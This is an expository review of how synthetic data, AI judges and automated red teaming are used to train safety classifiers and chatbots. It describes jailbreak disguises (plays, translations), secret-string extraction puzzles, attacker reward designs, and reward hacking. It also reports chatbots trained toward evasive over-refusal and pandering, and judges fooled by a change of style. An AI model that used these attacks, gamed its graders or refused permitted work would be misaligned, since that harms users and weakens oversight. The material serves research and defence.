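Before training a model on generated data, developers usually have a person or another model, called a verifier, reject the bad examples. Yi, Liu and colleagues (*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, 2025) started with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own output, filtered by a verifier, the generator produced digits that looked about as sharp as those from one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits became much worse.

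The verifier helps because it adds information that the generator lacks, but it also adds its own errors. In Yi and colleagues' mathematical analysis, repeated filtering reduces random noise at first, then pulls the model toward whatever the verifier treats as correct. A stricter verifier changes the speed of this shift but not its endpoint. If a school's verifier treated friendly teasing as bullying, the school's models would gradually do the same.

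Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyzed the case closest to guard models, a classifier trained on machine labels. Let φ be the chance that the verifier keeps a correctly labeled example and ψ the chance that it keeps a mislabeled one. Training succeeds if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data and the paper's other simplifying assumptions, the classifier is perfect if the share of wrong labels in the generated data, before any filtering, is below a certain limit, and always wrong if the share is above it. Without a verifier, correct and wrong labels are kept at the same rate, and the limit is 50 percent. A verifier that keeps 90 percent of the correct labels and 30 percent of the wrong ones raises the limit to 75 percent.

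This is encouraging, since few labeling models are wrong half the time. But mistakes in safety data can cluster. A model that labels 95 percent of messages correctly might still mislabel a particular coded insult every time. If the verifier makes the same mistake, collecting more data will reinforce it. A more capable verifier isn't always better. When Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained Llama 2 on its own news summaries, selecting the summaries with Llama 2 worked better than selecting them with the newer Llama 3.

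A verifier can cause the collapse it is meant to prevent. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organizations, such as hospitals and banks, that cannot pool their data and so compare synthetic examples with a small, unrepresentative set of real ones. They modeled the data as a bell curve, with each generation adding 200 samples. If the data accumulates without any selection, in theory about 99 percent of the original variance survives indefinitely. If each generation keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, the variance shrinks toward zero, quickly at first and then more slowly, even though all the earlier data remains.

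Safety filters can work in much the same way. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz's filter favors abuse that an existing classifier recognizes. Over several generations, a filter like this could leave a training set of increasingly typical insults. Qiao and colleagues had some success with a reference that several organizations build together without exchanging raw data. Companies with separate collections of abusive messages might be able to do something similar.

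### Where safety training has loops

Most of this research concerns models that generate text or images, as Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. A guard model produces labels, and training one once on synthetic messages does not create a feedback loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that train on one another's output. In this analysis, a model that learns only from synthetic data does not collapse if the source of that data is stable. A guard trained on the output of a fixed generator will have that generator's blind spots, but they will not get worse unless model output feeds back into training.

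Training each guard on its predecessor's labels is one way to create a loop. Suppose "you're dead" is a real threat in a third of the chats where it appears and a joke in the rest, and nothing in the message shows which. A guard that always picks the more likely label will mark every case harmless. The next guard, trained on those labels, will learn that the phrase is never a threat.

Taori and Hashimoto make the same point in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) with photographs of nurses and doctors. They suggest choosing labels in proportion to their probability, so that about a third of the ambiguous cases would still count as threats. They also prove a limit on how far a bias can grow if new human data keeps arriving. If one round of training shifts the bias by at most δ, and each round adds m human-labeled and k machine-labeled examples, the total shift never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m. The limit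 is ten times δ with 1,000 human labels and 9,000 machine labels per round, and twice δ with equal numbers of each.

Repeated machine labeling can also make a model ignore useful clues. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), each generation labels data for the next, and those labels determine which variables the final model may use. In tests on gene data, the selected variables drifted away from those that real labels would have selected. Retraining on real labels could not fully repair this, because the discarded variables were no longer available. A guard model might similarly stop treating a rare word as a sign of abuse, though this is only an analogy, since guard models do not usually have a separate step for choosing variables. Zhang and Chen found that keeping a fixed share of real labels helps. Accumulating data can also prevent the problem,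 but not if the machine labels have already made irrelevant variables look more useful than relevant ones.

A guard model can also influence its successor by selecting which messages people label, as OpenAI's moderation model did. If the guard confidently scores a new insult as harmless, people may never see the message and correct the score. Having people also label some randomly chosen messages would give them a chance to catch such errors.

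Loops also arise when a generator learns from its own output. Hui and colleagues' *ToxiCraft* added its best synthetic messages to the examples it imitated. Automated red teaming can do the same by writing new attack prompts that resemble earlier successful ones. If the system drops every kind of attack that the current guard blocks, later guards may be trained on few examples of those attacks and become vulnerable to them again. Qiao and colleagues analyze a similar kind of selection, though they did not test it on attacks.

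No one appears to have published an experiment that retrains a guard model for several generations on its predecessors' labels or on recycled synthetic abuse and tests each generation on real messages. The closest evidence comes from Taori and Hashimoto, who repeatedly retrained a text generator on data that included its own responses to prompts likely to draw toxic text. Toxicity and repetition both increased, but much less when the model chose words at random according to their probabilities than when it searched for the most likely sequence. Shumailov and colleagues used this kind of search in their Wikipedia experiment, which may have made the collapse worse.

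Ilin and colleagues' adversarial training also ran in rounds, but its generator learned to produce mislabeled examples, so the guard's decline is weak evidence about whether rare kinds of abuse gradually disappear from generated data.

### Why small languages may lose most

Rare insults disappear faster in languages with fewer messages. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 messages in English and 1,000 in Albanian, and each language has an insult that appears once per 1,000 messages. If each generation of data replaces the last, the Albanian insult has a 63 percent chance of vanishing within three generations. The chance for the English one is practically zero.

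Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse will reach communities with little data first and harm them most. Synthetic text can more easily outweigh a small collection of real text, and collecting more real text may cost more than these communities can afford. Automatic filters can worsen the problem by removing authentic but unusual language. For example, one widely used web dataset excluded any text containing one of about 400 "bad words," including slurs that the groups they target had reclaimed.

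The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it so far. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, to measure how predictable sentences in several languages were before and after they added generated text. They report that predictability changed most in languages with less data, and describe the result as preliminary. But the largest changes were in Swedish and Polish, which have far more text online than Albanian, another language they discuss. They also acknowledge that models may stabilize after some generations, and that telling a model which language to write in could reduce the loss.

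The developer of a guard model would have trouble detecting the loss. A gold test set of 1,000 Albanian messages would have a 37 percent chance of not containing the insult. The developer would need about 3,000 real messages for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once, and far more to measure how often the guard catches it.

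## AI feedback in place of human judgments of harm

When a model writes the examples, the developer chooses each label in advance. Existing text, such as users' messages or a chatbot's answers, has to be read before it can be labeled, and a model can do this in place of a person. For the WhatsApp messages described earlier, replacing experts' labels with a model's lowered the resulting classifier's accuracy only from 81.5 to 79.1 percent.

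Developers use such a model, called a judge, mainly either to guide a chatbot's training by comparing the chatbot's answers, or to check each message against a written policy.

### How a judge's choices train a chatbot

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the people who compare pairs of a chatbot's answers. Suppose a student asks the school's chatbot for a text making fun of Sam's new haircut. The chatbot writes answer A, which suggests asking Sam where he got it cut, and answer B, which is a cruel joke.

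The developer gives the judge the request, both answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The judge has to reply "A" or "B." Like any language model, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the developer turns the probabilities of the two letters into a preference for A:

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, p is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Judges often favor an answer because of its position, so the developer swaps the two answers and asks again. If the preference for the harmless answer is now 0.70, the average is 0.75. This average is a soft preference, which records the judge's confidence as well as its choice.

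The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores implies a probability that the first answer is better, σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss:

loss = −p × ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) × ln σ(r_B − r_A)

Suppose the reward model starts with scores of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. The difference of 0.4 implies a 60 percent chance that A is better, and the loss is 0.61. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the implied chance matches the judge's 75 percent, which takes a difference of about 1.1. If a person had simply chosen A, p would be 1, and training would keep pushing the scores apart.

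Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained their chatbots to maximize the average of:

(1 − β) × reward − β × distance from the original chatbot

The distance measures how much the chatbot's word probabilities have changed, and β was 0.05. Without this penalty, a chatbot may drift into unnatural text that happens to score well, a problem called reward hacking.

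### Constitutional AI and Google's comparison

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They first had a helpful-only model answer prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The model criticized its answer according to one of 16 written principles and rewrote it, then repeated this three more times with principles chosen at random. A model trained on the rewrites produced the pairs of answers for the judge to compare.

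The AI judge made 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, so the researchers needed no human labels for harm. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts while trying to bait a chatbot, and others compared the finished chatbots' answers.

In those final tests, crowdworkers rated the chatbot trained with AI feedback as less harmful than one trained on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. The comparison was not quite fair, because the workers who supplied the human labels had tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that," while the researchers told the final testers to prefer answers that explained the objection. The testers therefore marked down the human-trained chatbot for evasiveness it had probably learned from its labels.

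Too much training on AI feedback also made the chatbot overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." AI judges that reasoned step by step before choosing were overconfident, because their reasoning usually settled on one answer. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities these judges gave each answer to between 40 and 60 percent.

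Bai and colleagues did not isolate the effect of replacing human choices with a model's. Lee and colleagues at Google isolated it by using the same pairs of answers for both kinds of feedback. People rated 88 percent of the chatbot's answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76 percent after training on human feedback, and 64 percent before either. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

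The result is surprising because the judge's choices matched the original human choices on only about 70 percent of the harmlessness pairs, where guessing would match half. The reward model trained on the judge's choices also predicted human choices slightly less well than the one trained on human labels, at 69.7 percent compared with 72.1. Perhaps the judge's choices were easier to learn from because they were more consistent than the human ones. The harmlessness rating also does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would score close to 100 percent. Lee and colleagues tested helpfulness separately and found that the two kinds of feedback did about equally well, so their results do not show how AI feedback affects a single chatbot that has to be both harmless and helpful.

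They also trained the chatbot without a reward model. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the chatbot learned from the average rating, weighted by the probability the judge gave each score. This worked well for summaries and helpful answers, but they did not report a test on harm. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers have since extended the idea to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge uses to score an answer.

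Even so, AI feedback has not replaced human feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that methods for making general-purpose models helpful and harmless still rely mainly on people's demonstrations and ratings.

### Classifying from a written policy

Suppose the school decides to allow haircut jokes between siblings. It would need to collect new examples and retrain an ordinary guard model, but if the model takes the policy as part of its input, the school could add a sentence to the policy and use the new rule immediately.

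OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner, which the company uses internally; gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model; and gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from which it built the two safeguard models. The main test gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy.

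| Model | All policies correct | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 test | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

Most of the individual verdicts could still have been right with a score of 46.3 percent. If each message came with five policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each policy would get all five right 47 percent of the time. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, so readers cannot convert the score into an accuracy per policy. The improvement over gpt-oss-120b suggests that training a model to apply policies helps, although the differences are much smaller on the two simpler tests.

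OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer who wants the best accuracy on a difficult kind of harm may therefore still need many labeled examples. Reasoning through a policy is also slow and takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal model examines.

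In a newer test, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky according to its rules. They gave general-purpose models either the written policy or earlier moderation decisions, with ten typical posts for each kind of violation. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22.

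The written policy therefore worked about as well as a collection of real harmful posts. It was also faster to use, since including the examples made one open model about 6.5 times slower. Adding specific rules and exceptions to brief definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 percent.

Gemini's F1 of 0.60 still leaves many mistakes. It caught 67 percent of the harmful posts, but 45 percent of its flags were wrong. Bluesky's system caught only 12 percent but raised no false alarms. Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7 percent) were harmful, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The researchers also labeled the posts themselves instead of using professional moderators.

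### Whether the model follows the policy

A model can classify posts correctly without relying much on the policy, because it has already learned a common idea of harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with unusual policies to distinguish following the policy from relying on that learned idea. One policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe.

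On a set of prompts in four languages, these changes should have altered more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5 percent. With the researchers' standard policy, the judges were about as accurate as with no policy. A test that uses conventional rules therefore cannot show whether a judge is following them. OpenAI's tests may have had this weakness, since they used the company's own policies and its models may have learned similar standards in training.

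When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies, so they had not simply failed to understand instructions. Most also had no trouble with an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. But when the text was harmful in the ordinary sense and the sports rule allowed it, Anthropic's Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15 to 45 percent of cases wrong.

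Specialization does not seem to solve the problem, although only three of the 13 judges were specialized safety models. On random Bluesky posts, Meta's Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 with its usual rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from. Shieldstral, a guard model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34 percent of the random posts, more than ten times the share that Majumdar and colleagues considered harmful.

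Newer guard models can do well on some custom policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* reports F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.91 on rules about safety, finance, tax and prompt injection. On another set of custom policies, the model's scores ranged from 0.72 in a video game scenario to 1.00 in a language-learning one. Reasoning before answering raised its game score to 0.83 but lowered its score in a film scenario from 0.86 to 0.73. A developer would need to test each new policy on labeled cases, even if the model needs no new training examples.

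AI judges adapt more readily to new words than to new standards. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations had little negative effect.

Written rules also leave some questions open. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation requires deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values, whereas a model can only draw on past decisions. An AI judge could apply the school's current rule about teasing, but the school would still have to decide whether the rule is right.

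### Verdicts that change with wording or style

A good AI judge should give the same verdict when only the style of a text changes. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested this by having a model rewrite chatbots' answers in several styles. When the answers were written in a storytelling style, one judge's rate of missed harm rose by 24 percentage points, while people's verdicts hardly changed. The effect varied by style and judge, and bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

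Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in *Style Over Substance*, a later experiment that added fixed pieces of text before or after 600 otherwise unchanged answers. The additions barely affected the verdicts of most of the eight judges, though a few judges had specific weaknesses. Tone-only additions changed up to 2.1 percent of the vulnerable judges' verdicts. Rewriting a whole answer as a story changes it far more than adding a sentence does, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

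The instructions a developer gives an AI judge can affect its verdicts more than the style of the answer does. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing only the wording of one judge's prompt shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. If a company rewrote its judge's prompt between tests of two versions of a chatbot, it could mistake the effect of the new wording for an improvement in safety.

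Some AI judges also err consistently in one direction. Kath and colleagues describe research in which models trained mainly to follow instructions labeled too few messages as abusive, while models trained on human preferences labeled too many. These biases held across several datasets and prompts. A developer can measure and partly correct such a bias with a small set of human labels, but running the same judge again will not reveal it.

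AI judges are least reliable when someone is trying to get past a safeguard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,442 human-checked labels. Judges usually agree well with people on ordinary test sets, but in these attacks they were on average only slightly better than guessing. One reason is that some attacks try many versions of a prompt and count a success if the judge calls any of the answers harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent.

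Reinforcement learning can exploit a judge's mistakes in the same way. A chatbot tries many answers and learns to repeat those that score well, including harmful ones that the judge wrongly rates as safe. A judge that is accurate on a random sample of answers may therefore become less accurate on the chatbot's answers as training continues.

### When several judges make the same mistake

Asking several people and taking the majority verdict is a common way to reduce errors. Suppose three people each get 20 percent of cases wrong, independently. Exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6 percent of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8 percent. The majority is therefore wrong in 10.4 percent of cases, about half the error rate of one person.

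If a company instead runs one model three times, and the model mislabels the same 20 percent of cases each time, the majority vote is still wrong in those cases. Using three different models helps only if they make different mistakes.

Researchers measure this with the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. A panel of k judges is then worth roughly this many independent votes:

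effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. People also shared errors, but less than the models did, and had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by the same measure across three datasets, presumably also in groups of nine.

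That task did not involve harm, but a similar problem appears in safety judgments. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The three models were right 71 percent of the time on average, but their majority verdict was right only 68 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, which made the three judges worth about 1.4 independent votes. The three-point drop amounts to about nine pairs and could be chance, but voting clearly did not bring the large improvement that independent judges would have.

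Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since a label that three strong models from different companies all reject could be wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately flipping up to 10 percent of the labels on another dataset hardly changed the correlation in a panel of ten judges (five smaller models with two prompts each). However, those models made many more mistakes of their own, so wrong labels would probably matter more for the stronger judges.

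Weaker models sometimes improved a panel because they made different mistakes. On the safety pairs, six frontier models were worth 1.96 votes, and their majority vote was right 67.3 percent of the time. Adding five smaller open models raised these figures to 3.11 votes and 71.3 percent, but the panel of 11 still only matched the average accuracy of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok working alone.

### How reliable people are

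Human annotators get tired and interpret instructions differently, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that AI evaluators are usually more consistent. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. Averaging more labels reduces noise but not bias, so by this account it would improve human feedback more than AI feedback.

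People have shared biases as well. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and a chatbot trained on their choices became evasive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback can also make models pander to users, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Adding more workers with the same preference would not correct either problem.

Developers do not always check how well their annotators agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on human feedback, most of which did not report agreement in their methods. Agreement depends heavily on the cases. Majumdar and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two annotators scored 0.81 when labeling the Bluesky posts, but two of the researchers scored only 0.27 when choosing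 which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed. On such posts, an AI judge's disagreement with one person's label is weak evidence that the AI judge is wrong.

### Sending only some cases to people

Since models and people make different kinds of mistakes, a developer can have a model label most messages and send the rest to people. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to estimate, from the first model's output, whether a label is likely to be wrong, with the aim of reducing the combined cost of mistakes and human review. For example, if a mistake costs $10 and a review costs $1, reviewing a label saves money on average when the label has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong, assuming the reviewer is always right.

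The method also distinguishes missing evidence from gaps in the policy. If part of a conversation is missing, a reviewer may need to find it. If the policy does not cover the case, someone has to clarify the rule, because rereading the message will not help.

A simpler approach is to send a case to people whenever several AI judges disagree. In Kohli's results, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. Their majority verdict was wrong on about 280 items, so people reviewing the 681 items on which the models disagreed could have corrected up to about 251 mistakes. They would have had to read more than two thirds of the items, and would still have missed about a tenth of the errors. The dataset contained many items on which people disagree, so a typical stream of messages would probably need much less review.

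The remaining errors are a particular problem for safety because every model makes them. People have to check some of the messages on which the judges agree, and a similar check is needed when a single guard model chooses which messages people label. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes before choosing a voting method.

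A few human labels can also correct estimates based on many machine labels. Suppose a judge labels 100,000 messages and calls 3 percent harmful, but people check a random 1,000 and estimate that the true share is 4 percent. The school then has a better estimate of how common harm is, but still does not know which unchecked messages the judge missed. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer work that combines the two kinds of labels to recover human preferences, with mathematical guarantees.

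Such corrections can save only a limited amount of human labeling. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. A developer testing its strongest model may have no better judge available, and would then need at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge.

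## Automated red teaming in place of human attackers

In automated red teaming, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target system responds, and a judge model scores the response to help find bad answers. The developer keeps the attacks that work, using some as training data for the target or its guard model and some as seeds, which are examples for the attacker to imitate in the next round.

Suppose the school wants to know whether its chatbot can still be tricked into mocking Sam's haircut. The attacker model might write the request as a scene from a play. If the chatbot refuses, the judge model scores the attempt 0 and the attacker tries something else. If the chatbot writes the cruel joke, the judge scores the attempt 1, and the school adds the conversation to its guard model's training data as a harmful example, without anyone having to think up the attack or read the joke.

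In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on a large scale at DeepMind. The attacker and the target were both versions of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and the judge was a smaller version trained to recognize offensive replies. The researchers prompted the attacker to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It generated half a million questions, and 3.7 percent of them drew an offensive reply, giving 18,444 failures that no person had to provoke. But the judge was trained on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots, so the method still relied on people having done the unpleasant work once.

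Newer systems need less human material to start with. For *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia began with written goals, such as getting a chatbot to produce malware. A large model turned each goal into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a checklist for judging the response. The team then trained a small model to write attacks, giving it the lowest reward for garbled output, slightly more for a well-formed attack that failed, and a high reward for one that succeeded. The small model also improved on goals that were not part of its training, as measured by separate detection software. It had already received ordinary safety training, so developers can build an attacker without a helpful-only model.

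### Why attackers repeat themselves

Perez and colleagues also trained attackers by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for drawing offensive replies. The most successful attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40 percent of the time, but most of its questions were versions of one that often worked, and 78 percent contained the word "invisible."

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added two terms to the usual objective to prevent this. Their attacker learns to maximize the average of:

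success − β × unnaturalness + λ₁ × randomness + λ₂ × novelty

In symbols, this is R(y) − β D_KL(π‖π_ref) − λ_E log π(x|z) + Σ λ_i B_i(x). R(y) is the judge's score for the target's reply, y. The D_KL term, as in RLAIF, is a distance penalty, here for the attacker, π, moving away from an ordinary language model, π_ref. The third term rewards the attacker for writing a prompt, x, that was improbable given its instructions, z, which keeps it from becoming too predictable. Each B_i is higher the less the prompt resembles the attacks written so far. One version compares wording and another compares meaning.

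Suppose the play works on the school's chatbot 60 percent of the time and a translated request works 50 percent of the time. An attacker rewarded only for success scores 0.60 on average if it always uses the play and 0.55 if it alternates, so training pushes it to use only the play. Suppose instead that an unfamiliar attack adds a novelty bonus of 0.20, which shrinks to zero as the attacker repeats it. Once the play has lost its bonus, it scores 0.60 on average, while a translated request scores 0.70.

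The other terms can't replace the novelty terms. A heavier penalty for unnatural text makes the attacks more varied, but only by keeping the attacker close to a model that may be bad at attacking. Rewarding randomness isn't enough either, because an attacker can choose randomly among a few prompts it has already used. In Hong and colleagues' tests on older models, adding both the randomness and novelty terms made attacks much more varied without making them less successful.

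However, *PIPETTE* (2026), which deals with prompt injection, reports that attackers earned novelty bonuses by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving during training. To fix this, it keeps a record of strategies and rewards the attacker for using one that the record does not cover. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the attacker to use each attack with a frequency proportional to its reward. The school's attacker would then choose the play about 55 percent of the time and the translation 45 percent, if those were its only options.

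Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how fast attacks become less varied when only success is rewarded. An attacker and a defender trained against each other for 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update in each. Tava measured the average difference in meaning between attacks aimed at the same harmful request, then divided it by the figure for the untrained attacker. In three runs, this ratio ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so the attackers had lost more than a third of their variety. The share of first attempts that succeeded against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

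In two of the runs, variety rose at first, to as much as 1.66 times its starting level, so a short trial could give a developer false confidence. Tava stopped partly for budget reasons and after seeing most of the results, which makes the exact margins less reliable, but the three runs agree closely. Tava did not do a comparison run with a novelty bonus. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

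### Comparisons with human attackers

Perez and colleagues compared their automated attackers' questions with 2,598 written by people paid to provoke a chatbot. One of the attackers trained by reinforcement learning matched the people in variety and success. But about 36 percent of the human questions were offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of those from the attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3 percent of those from the untrained one. The automated attackers produced more innocent-looking questions that drew offensive replies, while people more often tested how the chatbot handled open hostility.

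In a much larger comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a public platform where people try to break protected AI systems. The challenges were technical puzzles, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string, and did not ask users to draw out disturbing content.

Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. On one puzzle involving a secret string, the success rate was 100 percent with automation and 71 percent without. On another, where the chatbot protected a database table, half of the users who automated succeeded and none of the manual users did, though only about four people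 had tried it by hand. Manual users did better on the other five challenges, including the most popular one, which they solved 33 percent of the time compared with 27 percent for users who automated. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation helps most with systematic searching, while people sometimes do better on puzzles that need a creative idea.

In one session, a program made 614 attempts on the database puzzle before a slightly altered request got through. In another, a person working on a secret string succeeded on the twelfth try by presenting the request as a game.

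The overall gap probably overstates what automation adds. The researchers initially classed any session with ten or fewer attempts as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries would usually have counted as a manual failure. People who write a program are probably also more skilled and determined. In 187 of the 347 cases that involved automation, the user had also attacked the same challenge by hand, so those results do not reflect automation alone.

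In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed people from more of the process. One part of their system searches recent research papers for attack methods, writes code for the promising ones, and tests them. It also combines ideas from the papers into new attacks. Another part chooses attacks from the resulting library, using a record of which combinations have worked before. The library began with four attacks devised by people, and the system added eight.

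The researchers tested it with 240 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-70B, a model Meta released in 2024. The success rate was 82 percent with the full library, or 86 percent according to another passage in the paper. It was 78 percent with only the machine-proposed attacks and 75 percent with only the human ones. The difference between those last two figures is about seven requests and could be chance. Software ran the human attacks too, so the experiment did not compare a machine with live people. People had also invented some of the "machine-proposed" attacks, which the system had found in published papers. The experiment does show that software can keep a library of attacks up to date, which would otherwise be repetitive work for a red team.

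Human skill looks more valuable in results on another target, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single fixed prompt written by one human expert succeeded 14 percent of the time. AutoRedTeamer succeeded 28 percent of the time, but the other automated search methods reached at most 5 percent.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

A success rate depends on who is attacking and how many tries they get. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners, so the average human result can greatly understate what the best human attackers can do. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than humans, though they may take less time.

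Automated sessions can succeed much more often than manual ones just because they make more attempts. On Crucible, automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts and manual ones eight. If every attempt, automated or manual, had an independent 1 percent chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once 1 − 0.99^8 = 7.7 percent of the time, and 472 attempts would do so 99 percent of the time, or about 13 times as often.

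In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and the measurements are valid. They liken comparing different quantities to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Researchers therefore have to specify which harmful goals count, what the attacker is allowed to do, what qualifies as success, and whether one success in many tries is enough. The judge also has to apply the definition of success correctly.

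To find out whether a model could replace the school's red team, a researcher would have to give both the same goals and the same judge, then compare them at equal cost or over equal time. The right budget depends on the threat, since a bored student might try eight times while a determined attacker could run a program all night.

### Training on generated attacks

Automated attacks can help fix a weakness as well as measure it. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard model that protects web-browsing AI agents from prompt injection. In an inner loop, an attacker rewrites malicious instructions until they get past the current guard. In an outer loop, the guard trains on the instructions that got through and is rewarded for giving the right verdict and locating the malicious text. The attacker then attacks the updated guard, so new training examples target its current weaknesses, whereas a fixed dataset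 increasingly consists of attacks the guard already catches.

This works only if the successful attacks are varied and actually harmful. In the school's case, a guard trained on thousands of plays might learn to catch plays but still be easily fooled by translations. Tava makes the same argument about narrow attackers, but it measures the attacks and does not test how much the defenders' protection suffers.

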